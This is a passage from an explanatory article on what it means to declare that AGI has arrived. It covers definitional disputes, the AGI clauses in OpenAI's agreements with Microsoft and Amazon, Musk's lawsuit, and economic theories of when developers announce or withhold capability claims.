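# Declaring AGI: quiet arrival, premature claims, and the incentives to announce or withhold

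## What it means to say that AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. This is a rough description, and there is no generally accepted test for AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 while writing about automated arms production, but hardly anyone noticed, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the dispute over the term by the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu. A few years later, some researchers needed a title for a book about machines with general ability. They felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to include even spam filters, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the phrase anew. For some years, it was used mainly by a small and rather unfashionable community. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026)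 that the term has since "steered trillions of dollars in investment".

Someone who says that AGI has arrived may mean that a system has the required abilities, that people have recognised that it has them, or that someone with standing has declared it. These can happen at different times and in different orders, though people usually conflate them.

Suppose a hypothetical company, Halden, finishes training a model in March that could do most office and laboratory work better than the people who now do it. Halden's engineers only ask it to write software, so nobody knows what else it can do. In November outside researchers get access and try it on tax law, drug chemistry and shipping schedules, and within weeks most of the field agrees that it is AGI. Halden's lawyers worry about the consequences of using that term, so the company doesn't declare AGI until the following June, fifteen months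 after the model first had the ability.

In a second version of the case, the March model is good but falls well short of AGI, and Halden needs money. Its chief executive announces AGI in April, and by May most newspapers and many customers believe it. The first model that is AGI comes out two years later, when the term has lost its force and nobody announces anything. Here the declaration comes first, then the belief, and the ability last. The belief can hardly be called recognition, since there was nothing yet to recognise. In both versions, a historian who took the date of AGI's arrival from Halden's press release would get it wrong.

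### The Charter's definition

Whether Halden's model "deserves the name" depends on the definition of AGI. The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI didn't specify a test or a judge in the Charter, but it did promise that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping that promise would require someone to recognize when a project is "close", and the wording leaves at least four questions open.

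The Charter doesn't specify which humans an AI must outperform. Beating the average adult at drafting a merger agreement means little, because the average adult can't draft one. Beating the best merger lawyer in London, who may also have software of her own, is a much harder standard than "outperform humans" first suggests. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, sets a much more precise but much narrower standard than the Charter's in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asks for an AI as good as "most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He says this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

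Whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" also depends on whether one counts tasks, jobs, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 40 sit at desks and earn 60% of all wages. A system that outperforms every desk worker and nobody else would meet the definition by share of wages but not by share of workers. Counting by task would change the result again, since a nurse may spend a third of her shift on records. Work that a machine does for pennies also soon stops being worth much, so a very capable system could shrink the market value of the work it is best at. It might then do most economically valuable work as measured at last year's prices, but never reach that threshold at current prices.

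Autonomy comes in degrees, and the phrase "highly autonomous" sets no threshold. A system that works alone for an afternoon before a person checks the result is autonomous in some sense, and so is one that runs a department for a year. It is also unclear whether a system counts as less autonomous when it could act alone but isn't permitted to. For example, a law requiring a human signature on every contract would restrict a system that could manage without one, but wouldn't obviously make it less capable.

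The most consequential ambiguity is whether the definition concerns what systems could do or what they actually do. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter post, praises the Charter's wording as checkable because "it pointed at payroll". This is true only if actual use counts. Payrolls show what work employers have handed over to machines, and employers hold back for reasons such as liability, habit and cost that have nothing to do with whether the machine could do the job. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, leans toward actual use. In The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, a report on a February 2025 podcast interview, he dismisses self-proclaimed milestones and asks for economic growth.

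Whether AGI could arrive unnoticed depends partly on how it is defined. If the term refers to what a system can do, AGI could exist for years before it affects any economic statistic. But it could hardly go unnoticed if the definition requires AI to be doing most valuable work, because the economy would have to change visibly before AGI counted as having arrived.

OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, an OpenAI page from around 2024, uses AGI to mean systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work, autonomy or value. The two meanings were already appearing together in 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published the week of the Charter, gives the official definition alongside the explanation that OpenAI wants to make machines smarter than people. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman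 (2026), writing as chief executive, restated the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone but did not define AGI. The Charter's definition still stands, so anyone holding OpenAI to its word has to rely mostly on that sentence.

Other definitions use different criteria. Researchers at Google DeepMind define AGI by cognitive breadth, meaning a system's profile across many mental abilities, regardless of their economic value. François Chollet, whose puzzles underlie the ARC-AGI tests, looks at how efficiently a system learns, meaning how little experience it needs before it can do something new. Huxiu calls such definitions incompatible, which may be slightly too strong because one system could satisfy them all, but a system can meet one and fail another. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Musser adds that generality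 and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He writes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### Four claims that can all be true

With ability, recognition and declaration held apart, it is possible to state four claims about AGI's arrival fairly exactly.

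1. Quiet arrival: AGI could come to exist without a recognised moment, because progress is gradual or because a developer keeps the system inside the company.
2. Premature declaration: someone could declare AGI before any system meets the definition that the speaker invokes or that binds the speaker.
3. Gain from announcing: a developer sometimes does better by saying that it has AGI.
4. Gain from withholding: a developer sometimes does better by staying silent.

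Quiet arrival and premature claims seem to conflict, since companies that rush to announce AGI would not let it arrive quietly, and companies that benefit from silence would not declare it too early.

AGI could arrive quietly at one company and be declared prematurely at another, or both could happen at the same company in different years. Both can even apply to a single model, if its maker announces AGI too early by the Charter's definition but an earlier model had already met a looser definition without anyone remarking on it. Premature declarations might also make quiet arrival more likely, since people who have heard several such announcements may ignore the next one.

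A company can sometimes gain by announcing AGI and sometimes by withholding the announcement, depending largely on who is listening. An investor may pay more for a share in a company that has AGI. A regulator may impose duties on the same company, and a business partner whose contract has terms that depend on AGI may owe it less, or more. A public announcement reaches all of them, so a company that wants only some of them to hear it may use a vague phrase instead.

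Evidence that a company would gain from announcing or withholding AGI does not prove that it acted on that incentive. It may profit from an announcement that is true, or stand to profit from silence when it has nothing to hide. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published over time. That is a respectable reason for saying less, but outsiders cannot easily tell it from a self-interested one.

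### Declaring as an act

A declaration can be more than a report that may be early, late or wrong. The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), sorted utterances by what the speaker does with them. Someone who states that it is raining is trying to describe the world, and fails if the sky is clear. Saying "I resign" or "I appoint you chairman" instead changes the world to fit the words, because saying it creates the resignation or the appointment. Searle called utterances of this second kind declarations. With few exceptions, they require an institution, such as a company, a church or a state, and a speaker with the right position in it. A declaration by someone without that position has no effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a person with no authority declares the liner QEII to be the *Noam Chomsky*, and the ship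 keeps its name.

An umpire's call is both sorts at once. "You're out" is a factual claim about whether the fielder tagged the runner, and the umpire may be mistaken or even lying. Yet if the call stands, the runner is out for the purposes of baseball, whatever happened at the base. Searle's explanation is that the argument has to stop somewhere so that the game, or the trial, can continue.

A declaration of AGI under a contract would work in the same way. It would make a claim about a machine, which could be false, and would also change what the parties owe each other. Without a contract, only the claim is left. At a press briefing in September 2026, a reporter asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he replied that the term no longer had a contractual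 trigger, and he later closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". In Searle's terms, Brockman was giving an opinion rather than an umpire's ruling.

The Charter's definition of AGI has no measurable boundaries, so a panel reviewing a claim of AGI would have to decide where to draw them before it could decide whether the claim was right. Baseball's strike zone does have boundaries that a machine can measure, which is why major league teams can now challenge a ball or strike call and have an automated system judge the pitch again (MLB, 2026). Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, a tally for the 2026 regular season, shows that players won 2,373 of 4,452 challenges, or 53.3%. Their success rate is this high, even though umpires get roughly 94% of pitches right, because players choose which calls to contest.

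The official dating of recessions is probably the closer parallel. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research does this, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes how. The committee looks at income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, with no fixed rule for weighing them. It does not accept the newspaper formula of two consecutive quarters of falling output, which would have missed the 2001 recession. It waits until it sees no room for doubt, and its announcements since 1980 have come between four and 21 months after the turning point. It announced the December 2007 peak on 1 December 2008, a year into the recession. The committee would change a date if it concluded that the date was wrong, but it has not done so since it began in 1978.

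Much of this carries over to AGI. Its arrival is a gradual process with many indicators, and the date may become clear only in retrospect. There is also a simple formula that everyone can apply and experts distrust. But no committee or other body has comparable standing to date AGI's arrival, and the people most often in a position to say whether it has arrived are the developers, who have a stake in the answer.

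The parallel with the umpire is also limited. An umpire's word can make a player out because the rules of baseball define what being out is, but declaring that a model can close a company's accounts doesn't give it that ability. A contract could make a model AGI for the purposes of the contract, and the model would still fail at whatever it failed at the day before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it, nobody loses ten pounds by saying that they are doing so. An announcement could still help bring AGI about indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which can help to make economic indicators positive by announcing that they are. An announcement of AGI might likewise draw in money, and the money might pay for a better model later, but the announcement would have been false of the model it was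 about.

Most of the companies and bodies with a say in whether AGI has arrived also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI has commitments under its Charter. Anthropic, a rival developer, makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train and run their models, so it gains from excitement about any developer's progress. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, sells no models, but developers cite its results. Amazon rents out computing power and, according to Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is one of the channels through which OpenAI sells its newest model. Microsoft is OpenAI's longest-standing large partner, and until April 2026 some of its rights and payments under their agreements depended on whether AGI had arrived.

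## Contracts that give a declaration of AGI legal effect

For almost seven years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft gave the arrival of AGI legal consequences. The companies rewrote the terms several times, changing who could decide that AGI had arrived, by what test, and what would happen next. Outsiders know some versions much better than others. The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as a lawsuit exhibit. The 2023 terms are known through journalists, who relied on documents and unnamed sources. The companies announced the October 2025 and April 2026 terms themselves, but in short bullet points that do not define AGI.

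### The 2019 licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, in a deal that did not cover AGI. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product to raise it would change the company's focus. It planned instead to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

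OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived, according to a page on the company's structure quoted by Fortune (2024). The page also excluded any AGI system from Microsoft's intellectual property licences and "other commercial terms".

*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news post from the 2026 trial that quotes the 36-page contract, reports that the contract's test for AGI was almost word for word the Charter's definition. The companies signed it in 2019, although Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reasoned that two companies signing such an agreement would need "something a little more concrete". The contract therefore left open the same questions as the Charter, such as which humans AGI must outperform and at how much of their work, and the board of one party, OpenAI, would have answered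 them.

It is less clear how much Microsoft stood to lose. Under the wording on OpenAI's page, a declaration would have withheld the AGI system from Microsoft but let it keep selling everything older. Press accounts usually describe a harsher outcome. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information and the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology. Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* describes an end to the whole partnership. The published wording supports the milder reading, but even then Microsoft would have been selling old models in competition with a partner that had a much better one.

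Microsoft agreed to the clause when AGI seemed remote. The Decoder repeats a description of it as one that "everyone laughed at" in 2019, and says it was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company. Some Microsoft executives had doubts but went along because the company was behind in AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Windows Central. The clause had become a serious matter by July 2024, when OpenAI had just placed itself near the second level of its own five-level scale of progress. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI might still keep its progress towards AGI to itself and then announce a sudden jump, because "everything changes" in its favour once it reaches AGI.

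### The 2023 terms and the $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the new agreement added a financial test for AGI. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison, that OpenAI would reach AGI under the agreement only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, who had accepted a cap on their returns. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

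Most of the $100 billion would have gone to Microsoft. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which California Insider described in its coverage of the 2026 trial, put the company's target return at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. The target would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20% a year until OpenAI met it. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Elon Musk, said in court that the yearly increases would more than double the figure in less than four years. At 20% a year, $92 billion becomes about $159 billion after three years and $191 billion after four. The Decoder notes that the figure in the AGI test had risen since 2023. The same model could therefore meet the test one year and fall short of it a few years later.

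Under the 2023 terms, as The Decoder describes them, OpenAI's board only had to determine that the company's AI was capable of generating $100 billion in profit, and Microsoft had to approve the method for working this out. OpenAI did not have to earn the money, so the terms are misleadingly summarised when people say, as they often do, that AGI meant $100 billion in profit. An earlier Decoder article, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, expected the threshold to take many years to reach because OpenAI did not foresee an annual profit before 2029, but that would follow only if actual earnings counted.

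A test of what a system could earn is a forecast, which requires assumptions about prices, costs and competitors. Suppose OpenAI has a model that could do the accounts of every mid-sized company. If no rival has anything like it, OpenAI can charge a lot and might expect $120 billion in profit over the model's life. If two rivals have similar models, prices fall and the forecast drops to $30 billion. The same model therefore passes the test only when OpenAI has no competition. Approving the forecasting method would have given Microsoft considerable influence over the result, even though the board formally made the decision.

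Reports differ on how the financial test related to the original definition. In December 2024 The Information described it as an additional condition, so a system would have to outperform humans at most valuable work and also be able to produce the money. In 2025 it described a separate provision, called "Sufficient AGI", that would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and left the board's original power in place. The board could still have declared AGI under the 2019 definition alone if the provisions were separate, but would have needed Microsoft's cooperation if a system had to meet both conditions. The 2025 report is more detailed and better explains why Microsoft fought that year to remove the AGI clause, since it would have had less reason to do so if it could already block a declaration.

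### The negotiations of 2025

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm to prepare for a possible initial public offering. It needed Microsoft's approval, which Microsoft withheld. According to The Decoder, Microsoft wanted to eliminate the AGI clause and extend its rights to OpenAI's technology past 2030, when the contract would expire. OpenAI refused to drop the clause and wanted to reduce the 20% of its revenue that it was paying Microsoft. The negotiators discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence" as the trigger, which would have kept a clause but set a much higher threshold.

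The clause mattered more to Microsoft because the company had few alternatives. The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, so Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's best system while still unable to build a substitute. But according to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that is right, Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration before 2030 than most accounts suggest. Nobody outside the two companies could check either claim against the 2023 agreement.

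Both chief executives expressed views about AGI that suited their companies' positions. Altman suggested that it was close. Nadella dismissed self-declared milestones and proposed growth of 10% a year in the world economy as the real test. A contract that used his standard might never have been triggered. Each man may have believed what he said. Altman had been predicting AGI for years, and doubts like Nadella's are common among people with no contract at stake.

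Windows Central, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI executives were discussing a declaration of AGI based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. A coding agent is a program that writes and tests software with little supervision. The article named neither the executives nor the product, and included neither confirmation nor denial from OpenAI. This is a second-hand report of a discussion, and it does not show that OpenAI planned to declare AGI.

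Such a declaration would have been premature under the contract's definition. Programming is one occupation, and a system that beats every programmer may still be useless at nursing, litigation or running a warehouse. OpenAI's board would have had to argue that the agent's abilities carried over to most other valuable work, or that writing software is so general a skill that the rest would soon follow. The second argument rests on a prediction, but the contract required a system that already outperformed humans.

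A declaration could have been useful to OpenAI even if it was wrong. Windows Central says Microsoft could have sued for bad faith but might have spent a very long time in court. But OpenAI would also have been in court while trying to persuade investors to buy its shares, and it would still have lacked Microsoft's approval for the restructuring. Microsoft was threatening to stall, which The Decoder says would have derailed the IPO and preserved Microsoft's existing rights. Executives in OpenAI's position could well have talked about declaring AGI to improve their bargaining position, without intending to do it. They could also have sincerely believed that the coding agent was close enough to AGI.

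### October 2025: the expert panel

The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October allowed it to restructure and left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%, valued at about $135 billion. Microsoft also gained a check on the board's power. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration.

The new terms also reduced what Microsoft could lose from a declaration. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so OpenAI could no longer withhold the AGI system itself. If the panel verified AGI, the revenue share would still have ended. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's research (the confidential methods behind its models), which otherwise ran through 2030. Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own software would still have to get them through Azure,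 Microsoft's cloud service, but only "until" AGI. The announcement does not make clear whether that meant until OpenAI declared AGI or until the panel verified it.

This difference could have mattered a great deal. Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology, limits on computing power would apply to its models "prior to AGI being declared". Read literally, the terms would have lifted those limits as soon as OpenAI declared AGI, while OpenAI went on sharing its revenue until the panel reached a verdict. If the panel then rejected the declaration, OpenAI would have freed a competitor from the limits without ending its own payments.

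The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the two companies named no members of the panel and published neither criteria nor a definition. The panel's task would have been hard in any case. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone can measure performance at economically valuable work before a system is in use, or when legal and ethical concerns are slowing its use. If the panel had insisted on evidence from real workplaces, it might have waited years after a declaration. It could have ruled within weeks by accepting laboratory tests, but with far more risk of being wrong.

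Under the published terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. Neither Microsoft nor the panel had any announced way to start a review. The panel was therefore a safeguard against a premature declaration but not a late one. If OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it, it would have kept paying Microsoft.

Microsoft might still have found out. Its research rights covered "models intended for internal deployment or research only", which would include a powerful system that OpenAI kept for its own use. But those rights would have been of little use if Microsoft didn't know the system existed, and the two companies had already quarrelled over what OpenAI shared. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, had complained for weeks that OpenAI was failing to meet its obligations, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's selective sharing made it hard for Microsoft's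 teams to understand some of its techniques.

Two months before the deal, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". Around the time of the announcement, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" at that point. The Decoder found it ironic that agreements worth billions could depend on a term of so little use. But a vague term can work well enough in a contract if the parties agree on who decides whether it applies, and the panel was given that role.

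The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced an investment by Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the day's news did not change their relationship. They confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026). The 2019 wording became public at the trial later that spring, but it is only a guess that the 2025 agreement still used that wording.

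### April 2026: payments without a trigger

The two companies amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. These payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, gives OpenAI's percentage as 20%. The companies did not disclose the cap.

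The announcement did not mention AGI, the expert panel or Microsoft's rights to research. Observers inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended. Willison qualified his reading with "As far as I can tell", while Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm's account of the deal, said without qualification that the clause was gone. The inference is fairly safe because Brockman said in September that no contractual trigger remained.

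OpenAI could no longer end the payments by declaring AGI, but their total was now capped and it could sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in return for no longer facing the risk that OpenAI's board or a group of unnamed experts would decide that AGI had been reached.

### What a declaration would have saved

If OpenAI had level revenue of $30 billion a year, all of it subject to the 20% share, a successful declaration that ended the payments at once would save it $6 billion a year, or $500 million a month. Applying these figures to every version of the terms shows how the conditions for obtaining that saving changed, although the 2019 terms may have had a different share or none.

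| Terms | Who could trigger the saving | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board alone | Up to $6 billion, but only on revenue from the AGI system |
| 2023 (reported) | OpenAI's board; for "Sufficient AGI", only with a method that Microsoft approves | Unclear, since reports describe an end to exclusive rights and do not mention payments |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, by declaring, and the panel, by verifying | $6 billion |
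| April 2026 | Nobody | Zero |

The entry for 2019 is based on the narrow reading of OpenAI's page, under which a declaration would have removed one system from the commercial terms. If that system had brought in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue in its first year, the saving would have been $600 million. The saving would have grown as customers moved from the older models.

Under the October 2025 terms, a nine-month review by the panel would have cost OpenAI $4.5 billion in payments that a quicker verdict would have avoided. The real figure might have been smaller, because the companies had also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period and did not explain how.

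Microsoft's loss would have been smaller than OpenAI's saving because Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI. If each dollar OpenAI saved was worth a dollar to its shareholders, Microsoft would have recovered about $1.6 billion of the $6 billion a year through its stake and lost about $4.4 billion. That is still a large loss, but a large shareholder has more reason than an ordinary supplier to avoid a ruinous fight over whether a system counts as AGI.

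Since April 2026, OpenAI has been unable to reduce these payments by declaring AGI. They may end before 2030 if OpenAI sells enough to reach the cap, regardless of whether anyone calls its models AGI.

### Amazon's $35 billion

The clause in the Microsoft agreement would have ended payments by OpenAI. Amazon's investment, announced in February 2026, raised the possibility of a contract in which AGI would trigger a payment to OpenAI. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion. According to GeekWire's analysis of filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first $15 billion was due by 31 March. Amazon could invest the other $35 billion whenever it chose, but either of two events would oblige it to do so. If OpenAI prepared for an IPO, Amazon would have at least four weeks from OpenAI's notice to buy the remaining shares. After a "Mandatory Funding Event", it would have five business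 days. The filing conceals what that event is.

Before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. It cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives, and said the terms were still under negotiation. The IPO condition did appear in the final agreement, which gives the report some credibility. The concealed event may well be the AGI condition, but the negotiators could also have replaced AGI with something else, such as a revenue target.

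GeekWire reported that Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and took this as a signal that the Amazon agreement had no AGI clause. Taken literally, his remark is compatible with the report, because it denies only that new agreements stop at AGI, as the Microsoft licence would have, whereas the event in Amazon's filing would trigger a purchase. Altman may well have meant to deny any role for AGI, though, since he was speaking in a television interview and not drafting a contract.

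If the event was AGI, OpenAI would have had a large incentive to declare it, but less than the $35 billion suggests, because OpenAI would have to give Amazon shares in exchange, at what appears to be a price already set. Forcing Amazon to pay would help OpenAI most if it needed cash quickly or if its shares had fallen below that price. If they had risen well above it, OpenAI would do better to sell to someone else. The obligation also expires at the end of 2028, which would give OpenAI a reason to declare before then. Amazon can choose to invest early, so its payment of the full amount would not by itself show that the concealed event had happened.

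### Musk's request to a court

Someone who is not a party to a contract may also want a declaration under it. Musk co-founded OpenAI, put $38 million into it in its early years, and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman in the Superior Court in San Francisco (Musk's *Complaint*, 2024). As The Decoder reported, he called GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, "an AGI algorithm" and argued that it therefore fell outside the exclusive licence Microsoft had held since September 2020. He made this allegation "on information and belief", a phrase American plaintiffs use for claims they believe but cannot vouch for themselves. He asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", as quoted in Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*.

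Musk's case on the facts was weak. He claimed in the complaint that GPT-4 reasons better than the average human, but The Decoder replied that reasoning was the model's weakness on some tests, such as the GAIA benchmark. Freethink cited a Google DeepMind paper that placed ChatGPT and its main competitors on the lowest of five levels of AGI, "emerging". Even if Musk was right about reasoning, a model can reason better than the average human and still be unable to do most economically valuable work, the standard in the 2019 contract. OpenAI had also reserved the decision on whether it had reached AGI for its board, so a judge would have had to overrule the board or find that it had neglected its duty.

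Musk's suit gave OpenAI reason to resist a finding that it had built AGI. It called his allegations "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024), and Altman feared that the suit was a ruse to get OpenAI's technology. A year later, in negotiations with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. As far as outsiders know, the contract's definition of AGI had not changed. But a ruling for Musk in 2024 would have taken GPT-4 away from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, at a time a competitor had chosen, whereas in 2025 OpenAI could have chosen both the time and the model.

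The litigation that followed produced no ruling on GPT-4. By October 2024 Musk was arguing in a second suit that the nonprofit he had helped found could not legally become a corporation, and Fortune (2024) wrote that his chances looked grim. The claims that reached a federal jury in Oakland in 2026 alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment by Altman and Brockman. On the day of closing arguments, The Information observed that AGI had come up constantly but had received little direct discussion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

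The jury found on 18 May, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The deadlines depended on whether Musk was harmed before various dates in 2021 and 2022, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains, and GPT-4 came out in 2023. Musk vowed to appeal. The result did not settle whether GPT-4 or any later model was AGI, or whether a court would be willing to decide that.

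### Having a reason and acting on it

From 2019 until April 2026, the Microsoft agreements gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a financial reason to resist. The agreements do not show that either company acted on these incentives. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI made no formal declaration in that time, even when one that the panel accepted might have saved it billions of dollars a year. OpenAI may have believed that it didn't have AGI, or expected the panel to reject the declaration. The contract terms are equally consistent with both explanations.

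Brockman cannot have been trying to end the payments to Microsoft when he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, because the trigger had been gone for five months. Showing that a contract did lead someone to declare AGI, or to avoid declaring it, would require evidence of what the people involved were thinking, such as board minutes or internal messages. The report about the coding agent comes closest, but it relies on unnamed sources describing a discussion that led to no declaration.

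## Theory: when a developer gains by announcing and when by staying silent

Relief from its payments to Microsoft was only one of the things OpenAI could have gained from declaring AGI, and other developers decide what to say about their models without any such contract. Economists have long studied what sellers reveal about their goods, and political scientists have studied what states reveal about their weapons. Their models help to explain when a developer would announce AGI and what outsiders can infer if it doesn't.

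### Who has to believe the claim

Announcing AGI helps a developer only if the relevant people believe the claim, and staying silent stops helping once the relevant people suspect that the developer has AGI. Which people are relevant depends on what the developer wants.

| What the developer gains | Whose belief matters | What they must believe |
|---|---|---|
| **By announcing** | | |
| Capital | Investors and lenders | The system will earn far more than its rivals |
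| Recruits | Researchers and engineers | The most important work is happening there |
| Customers | Businesses choosing a supplier | The system can do their work |
| Prestige | The press and the public | This developer got there first |
| Release from obligations | Whoever the contract or charter makes the judge | The system meets the agreed definition |
| **By staying silent** | | |
| Less regulation and liability | Regulators, legislators and courts | The system has not crossed any threshold that matters |
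| Less alarm | Rival developers and governments | The developer is not far ahead |
| Less espionage | Foreign intelligence services and thieves | There is nothing unusual to steal |
| Private use of the system | Competitors and trading partners | The developer has no special advantage |

The word "AGI" probably sways investors most. They are buying a share of future profits, which nobody can inspect, whereas a customer can test the model on last month's invoices. Researchers looking for a job are also fairly hard to fool, since many have friends inside the company. Public opinion hardly matters when a developer declares AGI to be released from an obligation. The expert panel could have kept OpenAI paying Microsoft even if everyone else believed that AGI had arrived.

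A developer that has told everyone its system outperforms people may find it harder to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. It also has to worry about theft, since spies don't need proof that the claim is true. If a foreign intelligence service thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Halden, the hypothetical company, has AGI, stealing the model may be worth the trouble. A false announcement could therefore attract about as many thieves as a true one.

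If Halden's model is good at finding new drugs or mispriced shares, Halden may earn more by using it quietly than by telling its competitors about it. Rivals can also learn something just from knowing that such a model is possible. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that even a proof-of-concept demonstration can increase competition.

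Halden could try to separate its audiences by showing the model privately to a few investors under a confidentiality agreement. It might then raise the money without alerting regulators or rivals, as long as none of the investors talks.

### Why silence can look like weakness

Suppose a shopkeeper sells apples in closed boxes that can hold up to 100. The law forbids lying on the label, but the shopkeeper may leave it blank or write something vague. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses this example to show why vagueness doesn't help. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a shopkeeper with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty. The shopkeeper knows buyers will reason this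 way and therefore writes the true number.

The same argument applies to developers whose capability lies anywhere between 0 and 1. If they all stay silent, investors value each at the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by proving its capability. Those still silent then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by doing the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer above zero has a reason to disclose.

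Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

AI developers don't meet the conditions for this result, which would otherwise rule out a quiet arrival because any developer with AGI would already have proved it. Grossman assumes that anyone can check a statement at no cost, which is reasonable for claims about apples but much less so for claims about "most economically valuable work". Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." No outsider can verify that statement from an AI company, which may have a better model on a server that only its staff can reach.

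### Costs, and the excuse of not knowing

Robert Verrecchia (1983) and Ronald Dye (1985) each explained why some sellers stay silent even when buyers are sceptical. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that both explanations are special cases of one model, in which a manager knows the cost of disclosing and investors have to guess it.

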